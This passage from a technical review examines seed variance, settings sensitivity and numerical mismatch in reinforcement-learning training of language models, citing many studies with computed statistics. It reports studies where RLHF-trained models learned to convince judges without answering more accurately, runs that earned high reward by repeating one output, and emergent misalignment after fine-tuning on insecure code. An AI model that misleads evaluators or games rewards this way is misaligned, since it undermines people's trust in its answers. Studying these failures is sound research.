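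Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. The base model averaged 25.6% over the six benchmarks, and the trained models averaged 37.7% and 43.0%. If gains of 12 to 17 points are typical, a standard deviation of 0.4 points is about 2% to 3% of the gain, which is below the 5% for PPO on Hopper, its steadier task.

Tanaka and Mahmood measured the gap between the 5th- and 95th-percentile runs as a share of the score range. At the end of training, this gap averaged 33% for PPO on their robots and 11% for TD-MPC. If the scores from RLVR on mathematics are normally distributed, the same gap is 3.3 standard deviations, or about 1.3 points, which is 8% to 11% of the gain. By this rough calculation, the gap for RLVR on mathematics is about a third of the gap for PPO on robots and similar to that for TD-MPC, the steadiest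 of the robot algorithms.

### Tasks where the model rarely succeeds

The small differences between seeds all come from tasks where the starting model often succeeds. Seeds should matter more on tasks where it rarely succeeds, because each run then learns from the few correct answers it happens to produce, and these differ between runs.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaC-GRPO*, show how scarce the signal can become. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve Sudoku puzzles from images, with eight attempts per puzzle. One comparison method, DAPO, discards puzzles whose attempts are all right or all wrong and draws new ones. When training reached the 9×9 puzzles, 99.7% of DAPO's groups of eight attempts were all right or all wrong, compared with 54.7% for their own method, which holds back hard puzzles until the model is ready for them.

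Out of 1,000 puzzles, DAPO would therefore get a useful signal from about 3, varying between seeds by roughly ±1.7, or 58%. The new method would get a useful signal from about 453, varying by about 3%. The model trained with DAPO solved 8.6% of the 9×9 puzzles, compared with 21.9% for the new method. With about 256 test puzzles of that size, evaluation noise accounts for only about 3 points of the difference, but this estimate doesn't include variation between training runs. The scarcity of useful puzzles suggests that DAPO's score would also vary considerably between seeds.

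Repeated runs of the GRPO baseline in the *Cue-GRPO* experiments show a larger spread on pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, which ranged from 43.3% to 47.8%. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 63% chance of getting credit for it, so problems at the edge of the model's ability strongly affect the score. Part of the 4.5-point range may be evaluation noise, because the same model could solve such a problem in one evaluation and miss it in another.

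### What three runs can establish

A standard deviation from three runs is a very uncertain estimate. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. For an estimate of 0.4 points, that is 0.2 to 2.5 points. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, and 22% of the time it is less than half the true value.

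Adding runs quickly makes the estimate of the spread between seeds more precise. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used four seeds at each of three model sizes when they reproduced OpenAI's early work on RLHF for summarization. With four runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between seeds is 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. If the spread is the same at all three sizes, pooling the twelve runs narrows the interval to 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

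Pooling the mathematics experiments in the same way, with three GRPO groups and the VC-PPO group, gives a standard deviation of 0.43 points with an interval from 0.29 to 0.83. This excludes VEPO, because its results follow GRPO's so closely, and assumes that the true spread is the same in all four groups. The pooled result makes a standard deviation of several points unlikely for experiments of this kind, which a single group of three runs could not rule out.

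With a standard deviation of 0.4, the sample-size formula gives three runs per method to detect a difference of 1 point, or four after a correction for small samples. Detecting a difference of half a point takes 11 runs per method, and a quarter of a point takes 41. If the true standard deviation is 0.83, detecting even a 1-point difference takes 11 runs per method, and if it is 2.5, about 100.

VC-PPO scored an average of 0.89 points higher than GRPO with three runs each, which just misses significance at the 5% level (t-test, p = 0.06). Shan and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly, but the data fit a real advantage of nearly a point better than they fit no advantage. VEPO's lead of 2.2 points on each model is much clearer. On the smaller model, the lead is five times its standard error even without matching the seeds.

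Three runs are even less informative about outright failure. If all three succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. No failures are reported among the 21 runs in the table, and pooling them would put the rate below about 13%. But researchers often stop a failed run, change a setting and start again, and the failed attempt may not appear in the paper.

Li Chen and colleagues report that they first applied GRPO directly to the base model. Most of the early reward depended on whether the model wrote its click in a readable format, and accuracy on their own screenshots never rose above 30%, although the base model had scored 70% before training. They then added a supervised stage, and the three repeated runs all start after it. The small spread between those runs was therefore measured on a method they had already adjusted until it worked.

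All the runs in each group also start from the same checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues found that some seeds failed completely when runs started from early pretraining checkpoints, so results that vary little between seeds from one strong checkpoint may vary more from a weaker one.

### Whether reinforcement learning is the less stable stage

The results of supervised fine-tuning also depend on the seed. In 2020, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, hundreds of times on each of four datasets, changing only the seeds. The best runs scored substantially higher than earlier papers had reported for the same model. The initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training data contributed about equally to the variance in scores.

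*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2021) traced failed BERT runs to gradients that vanished early in training, and made fine-tuning much more reliable with a low learning rate and longer training. These results come from an older setup. BERT is far smaller than current models, and several of the datasets had only a few thousand examples. Fine-tuning for classification also replaces the pretrained output layer with a random one, while current models usually keep that layer when they are fine-tuned to write answers.

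In a more recent case, Shan and colleagues trained two kinds of critic. The standard critics, whose accuracy depended heavily on the seed, learned by supervised regression to predict the final rewards of partial solutions from a fixed model, with squared error as the loss. The generative critics were more stable, and they learned through reinforcement learning, using REINFORCE with the reward $1-(r-\hat v)^2$, where $r$ is the observed result and $\hat v$ is the critic's prediction. However, the two kinds of critic also differ in design.

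An August 2026 study of reasoning in Greek found that changing only the seed moved one score by 7.7 points after supervised fine-tuning. That difference is many times the spread of the mathematics averages in the table, and larger than the range of pass@256 in the *Cue-GRPO* runs. But it is for a single score rather than an average over six benchmarks, and may be among the most extreme in the study, so it doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning is generally less stable.

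A fair comparison would train the same model with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, using many seeds and the same test for both. Without one, there is no good evidence that reinforcement learning is the less stable stage when the starting model is strong. Repeated reinforcement learning runs may also miss variation from the supervised stage. Li Chen and colleagues started all three of their runs from the same supervised checkpoint. When they instead started reinforcement learning from a later checkpoint of that stage, the average score on three external benchmarks fell from 66.3% to 64.4%, a larger change than any they saw between seeds.

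## How settings, numerical precision and code affect language-model training

The close agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence of robustness to settings, because researchers usually repeat a run only after they have found settings that work. In classic PPO, a larger network or an undocumented code detail could change the result more than the seed did. To look for the same fragility in language models, researchers have to change one choice at a time and train long enough for the effect to appear. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such tests. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.)

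### Forecasting a long run

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, with 16 answers to each of 48 prompts per update. Every 100 updates they tested it on 1,000 held-out problems, again with 16 answers each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. The fit leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress is less regular.

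For their preferred recipe, ScaleRL, the fit gave $A = 0.61$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ and $B = 1.92$. On that curve, the model makes 90% of its eventual gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000.

The largest test used a bigger batch and ran for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek spent on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, which gave a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed the forecast closely. However, by the published fit, the model had made 93% of the gain up to that ceiling by the halfway point and would make 98% by the end. The pass rate can therefore have risen by at most about 0.03 in the second half, so a forecast of no further change would also have been close.

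The S-shaped curve does matter for estimating the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual curve for pretraining, to the same 50,000 hours, and it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. When they left out the first 5,000 hours, it predicted 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times.

Neither curve can predict a collapse, because the formula can only rise when $B$ is positive and the ceiling is above the starting point. A good fit shows that training has been stable so far, but extrapolating from it means assuming that training will stay stable.

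Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times to measure how much runs vary. The fitted ceilings differed by at most ±0.015, and the team adopted 0.02 as its margin of error. That margin is too narrow for comparing two single runs. If the three ceilings were evenly spaced over that range, their standard deviation was 0.015, and two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 0.04 about 5% of the time.

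### Which choices change the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues tested most choices twice. They first added each one to a baseline similar to GRPO, in runs of typically 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and took them out one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run.

| Choice | Added to the baseline | Removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO loss instead of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower progress ($B$ falls from 2.01 to 1.77) |
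| 32-bit arithmetic in the output layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference |
| Leaving out prompts whose answers all get the same reward | Higher ceiling | Ceiling within 0.02 |
| Sending new weights to the generating machines at once | Similar ceiling, much faster progress | Ceiling within 0.02 |
| Averaging the loss over each prompt | Higher ceiling | Ceiling within 0.02 |
| Normalizing advantages over the whole batch | Similar results | Ceiling within 0.02 |

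Almost all the effects on the ceiling disappeared once the other choices were in place. Several choices may guard against the same problem, so removing one does little harm while the others remain. This was true of PPO's clip on robots, as long as the code included enough other safeguards. The early estimates of the ceiling may also have been poor. On ScaleRL's own curve, a run has made only about 70% of its gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, so the rest has to be extrapolated from the fit.

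The paper's abstract lists the method for handling answers from older versions of the policy among the choices that mainly affect speed, but an appendix describes it as one of the few that shift the performance ceiling. The runs that each left out one choice support the abstract.

Three larger changes raised the fitted ceiling of the full recipe. Using a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, raised it to 0.71. Allowing answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the 8-billion-weight model's ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, and so did increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 answers. The last two gains are close to the difference chance could produce between single runs, although scores on outside tests also improved.

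Both changes slowed early progress. After 8,000 GPU-hours, the run with long answers had made about 34% of its eventual gain, compared with 90% for the ordinary recipe. A researcher who stopped there could easily have picked the option with the lower eventual performance. Classic reinforcement learning has the same problem, since the best settings for a short Atari run may not suit a long one.

How much tuning a loss needs may matter more than its score after tuning. With DAPO's loss, raising the upper clipping limit increased the performance ceiling up to a point and then lowered it. With CISPO, Khatri and colleagues saw no significant difference between limits of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO, which uses one probability ratio for the whole answer, worked poorly with a clipping range of the size its inventors recommended. It worked with a range about ten times as wide, and small changes to that wider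 range made little difference.

### Recipes that became unstable

The recipes differed in how long they trained stably, but a test that ended at 3,000 GPU-hours would not have shown this. The baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. DAPO with a higher clipping limit lasted about 5,000, a version with the 32-bit output layer about 6,000, and a version with CISPO about 7,000. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after 6,000.

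Khatri and colleagues link many of these failures to truncation. When the model writes past its token limit, the software cuts the answer off and loses a usable training example. With 768 answers per batch, training usually deteriorated when 10–15% of answers were truncated, and did not recover without intervention. With ScaleRL, the model is instructed to stop thinking and answer when it nears the limit, and truncation stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. On Scout, truncation stayed below 2%.

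The evidence that truncation is the cause is only correlational. A model that is already deteriorating may ramble, so longer answers could be a symptom. Either way, the truncation rate is easy to monitor and was a warning sign.

Some GSPO runs instead diverged suddenly in the middle of training. The 8-billion-parameter model recovered when training was restarted from an earlier checkpoint. On Scout, repeated restarts did not help, and Khatri and colleagues could not find a bug that explained the divergence.

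### Two programs, two probabilities

Large training systems usually write answers with one program, built for speed, and update the weights with another. Both can hold the same weights and still compute slightly different token probabilities, which is the *training–inference mismatch*. It enters training as follows:

1. The generating program computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores to probabilities and samples a token.
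2. The training program reads the finished answer and computes the scores again.
3. The two programs add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they assign the chosen token slightly different probabilities.
4. The algorithm divides the training program's probability by the generating program's to get the ratio $\rho$. Before any update this should be exactly 1, but it isn't.
5. The update treats the difference as a real change in the policy.

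Rounding can turn a negligible difference into a noticeable one. Suppose the two programs compute scores of 20.06 and 20.07 for the same token. Between 16 and 32, the bfloat16 format can store only multiples of 0.125, so the scores become 20 and 20.125. Probabilities depend on the exponential of the score, and $e^{0.125} \approx 1.13$, so the token's odds against any other token differ by 13% between the programs, compared with 1% without rounding.

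Small errors also multiply over a long answer, because the probability of the answer is the product of its token probabilities. The table covers two cases. In one, the training program's probability is 0.1% lower than the generating program's at every token. In the other, the error at each token is random and independent, with a standard deviation of 1%.

| Tokens in the answer | Ratio for the whole answer if every token is 0.1% too low | Typical factor from random 1% errors |
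|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 2.7 |

Consistent errors add up over the length of an answer, so after 10,000 tokens the two programs' probabilities for it differ by a factor of more than 20,000. Random errors partly cancel, so they grow only with the square root of the length.

GRPO avoids this product by using a separate ratio for each token, which keeps the numbers manageable but ignores how much the earlier tokens changed the chance of reaching that point in the answer.

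### Repairs to the mismatch

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, found in 2025 that the mismatch was especially large in the output layer, which produces the token scores. It responded by using 32-bit arithmetic for that layer in both programs. In the tests by Khatri and colleagues, this change raised the baseline's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. That gain is well above the variation they measured between runs, although they measured it on the more stable ScaleRL. The change made little difference in the full 8-billion-weight recipe, but it improved training on Scout. It is therefore better understood as protection that some combinations of model and algorithm need than as a fixed gain.

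*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposed switching from bfloat16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 gives three more of them to precision, so its rounding steps are eight times finer. In the example above, both programs would store the score as 20.0625, and the difference would disappear. But FP16 has a much narrower range. It can't store numbers above about 65,000, and very small gradients become zero unless the software scales them up first.

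*Mixture-of-experts* models, such as Scout, have an additional source of mismatch. They send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. A component called the router scores the experts and picks those with the highest scores. If two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can make the training program pick a different one, and the token then passes through different weights. Suppose a model makes such a choice in each of 40 layers. An answer of 5,000 tokens then involves 200,000 choices, and if the programs differ on 0.1% of them, 200 choices change.

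Ma, Zhang and colleagues proposed *routing replay* in 2025. It records which experts the model uses during generation and reuses those choices in training. This stops the choice of experts from changing between the two, but ordinary rounding differences remain.

Another approach is to leave the mismatch in place and correct for it with *importance sampling*. Suppose the generating program picks token A with probability 0.5 and the training program would pick it with probability 0.6. Weighting each sampled A by $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ and each sampled alternative by $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ makes the average match the training program's. The same correction works for answers from an older policy.

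The trouble comes from rare tokens. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.00001 and the training program gives it 0.001, its weight is 100, and one token can dominate the update. CISPO caps the weight:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i,t} \text{sg}\left(\min(\rho_{i,t},\, \varepsilon_{\max})\right) A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$, and sg means training treats the weight as a fixed number. With a cap of 4, the token in the example counts 4 times instead of 100. The cap introduces some bias but limits the noise. PPO's clip can remove a token's gradient once its ratio has moved too far, which may explain why DAPO is more sensitive to the exact limit.

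### Several updates on one batch

In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to run Python code while solving mathematics problems. They first fine-tuned the models on worked examples from a stronger model, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

Training quickly collapsed when each batch of answers was split into four parts and the weights were updated after each part. By the fourth update, the answers came from a policy three updates old. Training was stable with one update per batch, which meant the data were always fresh. Adding routing replay improved the final score further and limited the mismatch.

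Cheng and colleagues argue that tools make stale data more dangerous. The model didn't write the text that a tool returns, and this unfamiliar text makes the model more likely to produce tokens of extremely low probability. This is plausible, but they don't test it against similar training without tools, and they report no repeated runs. Splitting a batch makes each update noisier as well as more stale, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of noise and staleness.

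Stale data don't always cause collapse. ScaleRL learned from answers up to eight updates old and stayed stable for 100,000 GPU-hours. It differed in nearly everything else, including its loss, its 32-bit output layer and its lack of tools, so a delay that is safe for one system may be unsafe for another.

The amount of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also affected whether runs collapsed. Cheng and colleagues started runs from checkpoints taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the worked examples, and only the 8-pass run avoided collapse. After one pass, the model called tools often but badly, and reinforcement learning strengthened this behavior. After 16 passes, it solved more problems on the first attempt than after 8, but its training–inference mismatch was about five times as large. Choosing the starting checkpoint by accuracy alone would therefore have led to a collapsed run.

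### Falling entropy

Reinforcement learning can also stall because the model's answers become too similar. *Entropy* measures how spread out a policy's choices are:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

In *entropy collapse*, the policy concentrates its probability on so few tokens that it hardly tries anything new. For example, four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39, but if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. After a collapse, all answers to a prompt tend to get the same reward, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

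DAPO counters this by raising the upper clipping limit, which mainly restrains rare tokens, from the usual 0.2 to 0.28. A token with a probability of 0.05 can then rise to 0.064 instead of 0.06 in one round of updates.

Entropy can fall during healthy training, because a model should become more certain about how to solve a problem as it learns. A fall is a warning sign only if it happens before the model has found good answers. Entropy declined in every experiment by Khatri and colleagues, including the stable ones. Their runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 answers had almost identical entropy at each step, yet the larger batch gave much better results on outside tests. This is a clear counterexample to the 2025 proposal by Cui and colleagues that entropy predicts performance.

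### Evidence that simple recipes work

*JustRL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights using a deliberately simple recipe with fixed settings. Its success shows that elaborate schedules and safeguards are not always necessary. It is weaker evidence that training is robust to changes in settings, because success with one recipe doesn't show what would happen at twice the learning rate.

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. For each algorithm, they planned to try three learning rates, three strengths of the KL penalty and three values of one other setting, on three tasks. Two tasks were summarizing forum posts, with different rewards, and the third was helpful and harmless chat.

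They then compared the best version of each algorithm with the model before reinforcement learning, using a larger Gemma model as the judge.

| Algorithm | Wins on summaries | Wins on chat |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, which trains directly on preferences | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Deep Q-learning | 35% | 42% |

With 200 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the top three are indistinguishable. PPO's scores were about 10 points lower, a more convincing difference that is consistent with Ahmadian and colleagues' results. Deep Q-learning made the model worse even with its best settings.

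Spangher and colleagues call careful tuning essential, but they publish only the tuned results, without the scores for other settings or the spread between seeds. Readers therefore can't tell how much worse each algorithm performs without tuning. Some runs earned high rewards while repeating the same output. The best learning rate was usually the lowest one tested, so even lower rates may work better.

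In their table of best settings, REINFORCE with a baseline did best with the same three settings on all three tasks, which is encouraging. Its sensitivity on these tasks would be zero by the measure Adkins and colleagues used for robots, since tuning each task separately gains nothing. The best settings for PPO and GRPO differed between tasks, though perhaps only by chance.

In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) started from an almost bare algorithm and added features one by one. The bare version treats each problem as a *contextual bandit*, a task with a single choice and an immediate reward. The model writes one answer to each of 32 problems, and the algorithm uses the reward of 0 or 1 without subtracting a baseline. The table gives the share of test problems solved by three models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights.

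| Model and test | Before training | Bare algorithm | With GRPO's advantage | With 64 answers per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA, GSM8K | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| OLMo, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA, MATH | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, MATH | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

None of the six combinations collapsed, and even the bare algorithm improved five of them. The gains on GSM8K probably overstate the improvement in reasoning. All three models started with higher scores on MATH than on GSM8K, although MATH problems are much harder, which suggests that the checker couldn't read the format of their early GSM8K answers.

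The choice of model and test made more difference than any feature of the algorithm. Increasing the batch from 32 to 128 problems, with eight answers per problem, changed scores by −0.02 to +0.05. Xie and colleagues summarize this as a gain of 0.00 to 0.05, which omits LLaMA's small loss on GSM8K. They mention no repeated runs. Sampling noise alone gives the difference between two GSM8K scores a standard error of up to 0.02, so the smallest effects could be due to chance.

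How answers are divided among prompts can matter. With 256 answers per update, Qwen scored 0.56 on GSM8K when trained on eight answers to each of 32 prompts, but 0.40 when trained on one answer to each of 256 prompts. Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 answers per prompt. The two results are compatible if training needs several answers per prompt for a useful comparison but gains little from many more.

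### Where simple recipes fail

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained models on a single problem, with one answer per update and five runs per setting. In one case, LLaMA's score on the full MATH test rose from about 0.02 to about 0.4 after training on one grade-school problem. Scores differed by about 0.1 across the five runs, much more than they did across the repeated runs with larger datasets and models. OLMo also learned to solve its training problem, but its test score didn't improve.

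Changing the rewards for correct and wrong answers from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 made training fail. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, so noise or the details of the update caused the failure. If the model is right 10% of the time, rewards of 1 and 0 produce reward updates only from that 10%, and each update makes a correct answer more likely. With rewards of 0 and −1, the updates come from the other 90%. Each makes a wrong answer less likely, but the freed probability spreads over all other answers, most of which are also wrong. The average squared reward is also nine times as large, which makes the updates noisier. GRPO is unaffected by this change because it subtracts the group's mean reward.

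Training on a single very hard problem caused another failure. When the model initially solved the problem less than 5% of the time, it still learned to solve it, but its test score then fell sharply, often below its starting value. Using GRPO's advantage prevented the fall in two of five LLaMA runs and three of five Qwen runs, so identical settings led to collapse in half of the runs.

Training on one problem is far from normal practice, and a varied dataset would probably prevent some of this damage. Hu and colleagues conclude that simple methods are enough when the model is good and the data is moderately difficult, and that research should focus on the extreme cases.

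### A finding that came partly from bugs

Errors in the code can produce a misleading result that repeats across seeds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that, on reading comprehension and programming tasks, ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing people without making their answers more accurate. Researchers building on this work reran part of the reading experiment with the published code and saw the same pattern, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But in several runs the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

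The code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the language model could process 4,096. For most questions, the remaining text didn't contain the answer, so the language model could do little except guess and argue persuasively. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, so it couldn't check the argument against the story.

The researchers then gave both models the full story, switched to a language model that could read longer texts, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the text again in the new setup, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the earlier drop, and the original model, prompt or training settings must have contributed. The rerun covered one reading experiment, without human judges.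 The researchers did not retrain on the programming task, where the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

The original authors replied that many RLHF systems shorten their inputs, particularly where computing power is limited. They said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read a long document, and they stood by their claim of unintended deception. Their defence is reasonable for the reward model, since real judges often know less than they should, but weaker for the language model, which had to answer questions about a story it couldn't read. The original paper also didn't mention the cuts, so readers couldn't judge how realistic the setup was.

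### Which failures are new

| Failure in language models | Closest case in games and robots | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse after several updates on one batch | PPO without its clip | A mismatch can make even fresh data slightly off-policy |
| Entropy collapse | Agents that settle early on one poor behaviour | The policy is already concentrated before training |
| Failure when every reward is 1 lower | DDPG's failure when rewards are multiplied by a small number | Comparing answers within a group removes the problem |
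| Missing text in the training code | Versions of TRPO with very different scores | The bug changes which behaviour earns a reward |
| Too many truncated answers | Time limits on episodes | The model controls how much it writes |
| Training–inference mismatch | Rounding differences that separated runs on Breakout | The error enters the update itself |
| Different experts in generation and training | None | It requires a network with a router |

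The mismatch is the clearest new problem. In the Breakout experiment, rounding made two runs diverge, but each agent still learned from its own actions with the correct probabilities. In a language-model system that uses two programs, rounding makes the recorded probabilities wrong, and a fixed seed would reproduce the error instead of removing it.

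## Different behaviour behind the same score

Repeated training runs on mathematics produce models with benchmark averages within about a point of each other. The average doesn't show which questions a model gets right or how it behaves outside the test, so models with the same score can still differ considerably in both.

### Agreement between runs

Two runs of one recipe can get the same score while answering different questions correctly. Suppose each run answers 60% of a test correctly. If they succeed on exactly the same questions, both are right on 60% of the test. If they never miss the same question, their misses cover 80% of the test, and both are right on only the remaining 20%. If their successes were independent, both would be right on 36%.

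If each run has accuracy $a$ and both are right on a share $c$ of the questions, then both are wrong on $1 - 2a + c$. The share on which they are both right or both wrong is therefore

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - 2a + 2c$$

In the example, this is 100%, 20% or 52%.

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) measured how often runs with different seeds agree after supervised fine-tuning, using two models and 12 classification tasks with ten seeds per task. They define *consistency* as the share of questions to which two runs give the same answer, averaged over all 45 pairs of runs. *Correct-consistency* counts only the questions that both runs answer correctly.

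The table gives results for Llama3.2-3B, trained with LoRA, on six tasks with two possible answers each. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The last column is the agreement expected if the runs' errors were independent.

| Task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | Consistency | Correct-consistency | Agreement if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
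| SST2 (sentiment) | 96.8% | 0.27 | 98.3% | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 84.0% | 0.56 | 90.3% | 79.2% | 73.1% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 80.1% | 0.57 | 86.7% | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| WiC (word meanings) | 68.7% | 1.58 | 85.9% | 61.6% | 57.0% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 72.5% | 1.62 | 81.1% | 63.1% | 60.1% |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version (logical inference) | 68.7% | 2.77 | 71.7% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

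On MultiRC, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.57 points across runs, yet two runs gave different answers to 13% of the questions. The scores were close because the disagreements mostly cancel out. If two runs disagree on $D$ questions, and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run, their scores typically differ by about $\sqrt{D}$ questions. With 130 disagreements on a 1,000-question test, that is 11 questions, or 1.1 points. With 1,300 disagreements on a 10,000-question test, it is 36 questions, or 0.4 points, so the scores are closer on the longer test even though the runs disagree just as often.

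Runs can also agree closely even when their scores vary widely. RoBERTa-large, the older model in the study, had a standard deviation of 7.35 points on BoolQ, but its consistency was 86.8%, higher than Llama's. One failed run could explain this, since nine runs at 85.5% and one at 61% would give the same mean and standard deviation. Bui and colleagues conclude that LoRA reduces the spread in scores but has little effect on consistency. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the two models differ in much more than the training method, and Llama's consistency on MultiRC was 12 points higher than RoBERTa-large's.

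Measuring agreement takes more care when a model samples its answers, because two attempts by the same model can have different outcomes. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, two attempts have the same outcome with probability $1 - 2p(1-p)$, which is 82% at $p = 0.9$ and 50% at $p = 0.5$. Finding the effect of the training seed in RLVR therefore requires comparing the agreement between two runs with the agreement between two evaluations of one run.

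### Many solutions to one training problem

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this is a common reason why models fail in use. They distinguish underspecification, which can give identically trained models different faults, from a structural flaw in the data, which affects them all. For example, if doctors have marked suspicious skin lesions with ink, a model trained on the photographs will learn to look for ink, whatever the seed.

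A model with two weights shows how training runs with the same score can behave differently. It predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and in the training data $x_1$ and $x_2$ both always equal the correct answer, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays constant. Training that starts from weights of 0.3 and −0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3, while training that starts from −0.1 and 0.3 ends at 0.3 and 0.7. The two trained models make identical predictions on data like the training data, but when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first predicts 0.7 and the second predicts 0.3.

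D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 from random weights and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from one pretrained checkpoint. The BiT runs differed only in the seed and the method of setting initial values for fine-tuning. The table gives mean accuracy and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
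|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (standard test) | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

A run's score on the standard test poorly predicted its score on the altered images, so choosing the run with the best standard score would not reliably pick the most robust one. Two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 16% of the standard images and 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 6% and 25% for two BiT runs. The BiT runs, which shared a pretrained starting point, agreed much more closely, but a quarter of their ObjectNet predictions still depended on the fine-tuning run.

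Reinforcement learning leaves even more of the model's behaviour undetermined when the reward depends only on the final answer, because many ways of reasoning can earn it. For example, the two runs from an early checkpoint had the same training reward but different test results. Training on mathematics also doesn't directly reward any particular way of responding to a request for medical advice, for instance.

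### Misalignment after supervised fine-tuning

*Emergent misalignment* is harmful or deceptive behaviour on unrelated questions after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably it appears. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 code examples using supervised LoRA and two seeds. As a control, they trained each model on secure code. Another language model rated the alignment of the answers to 240 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code model scored than its control, for the five models with a significant gap on at least one seed.

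| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

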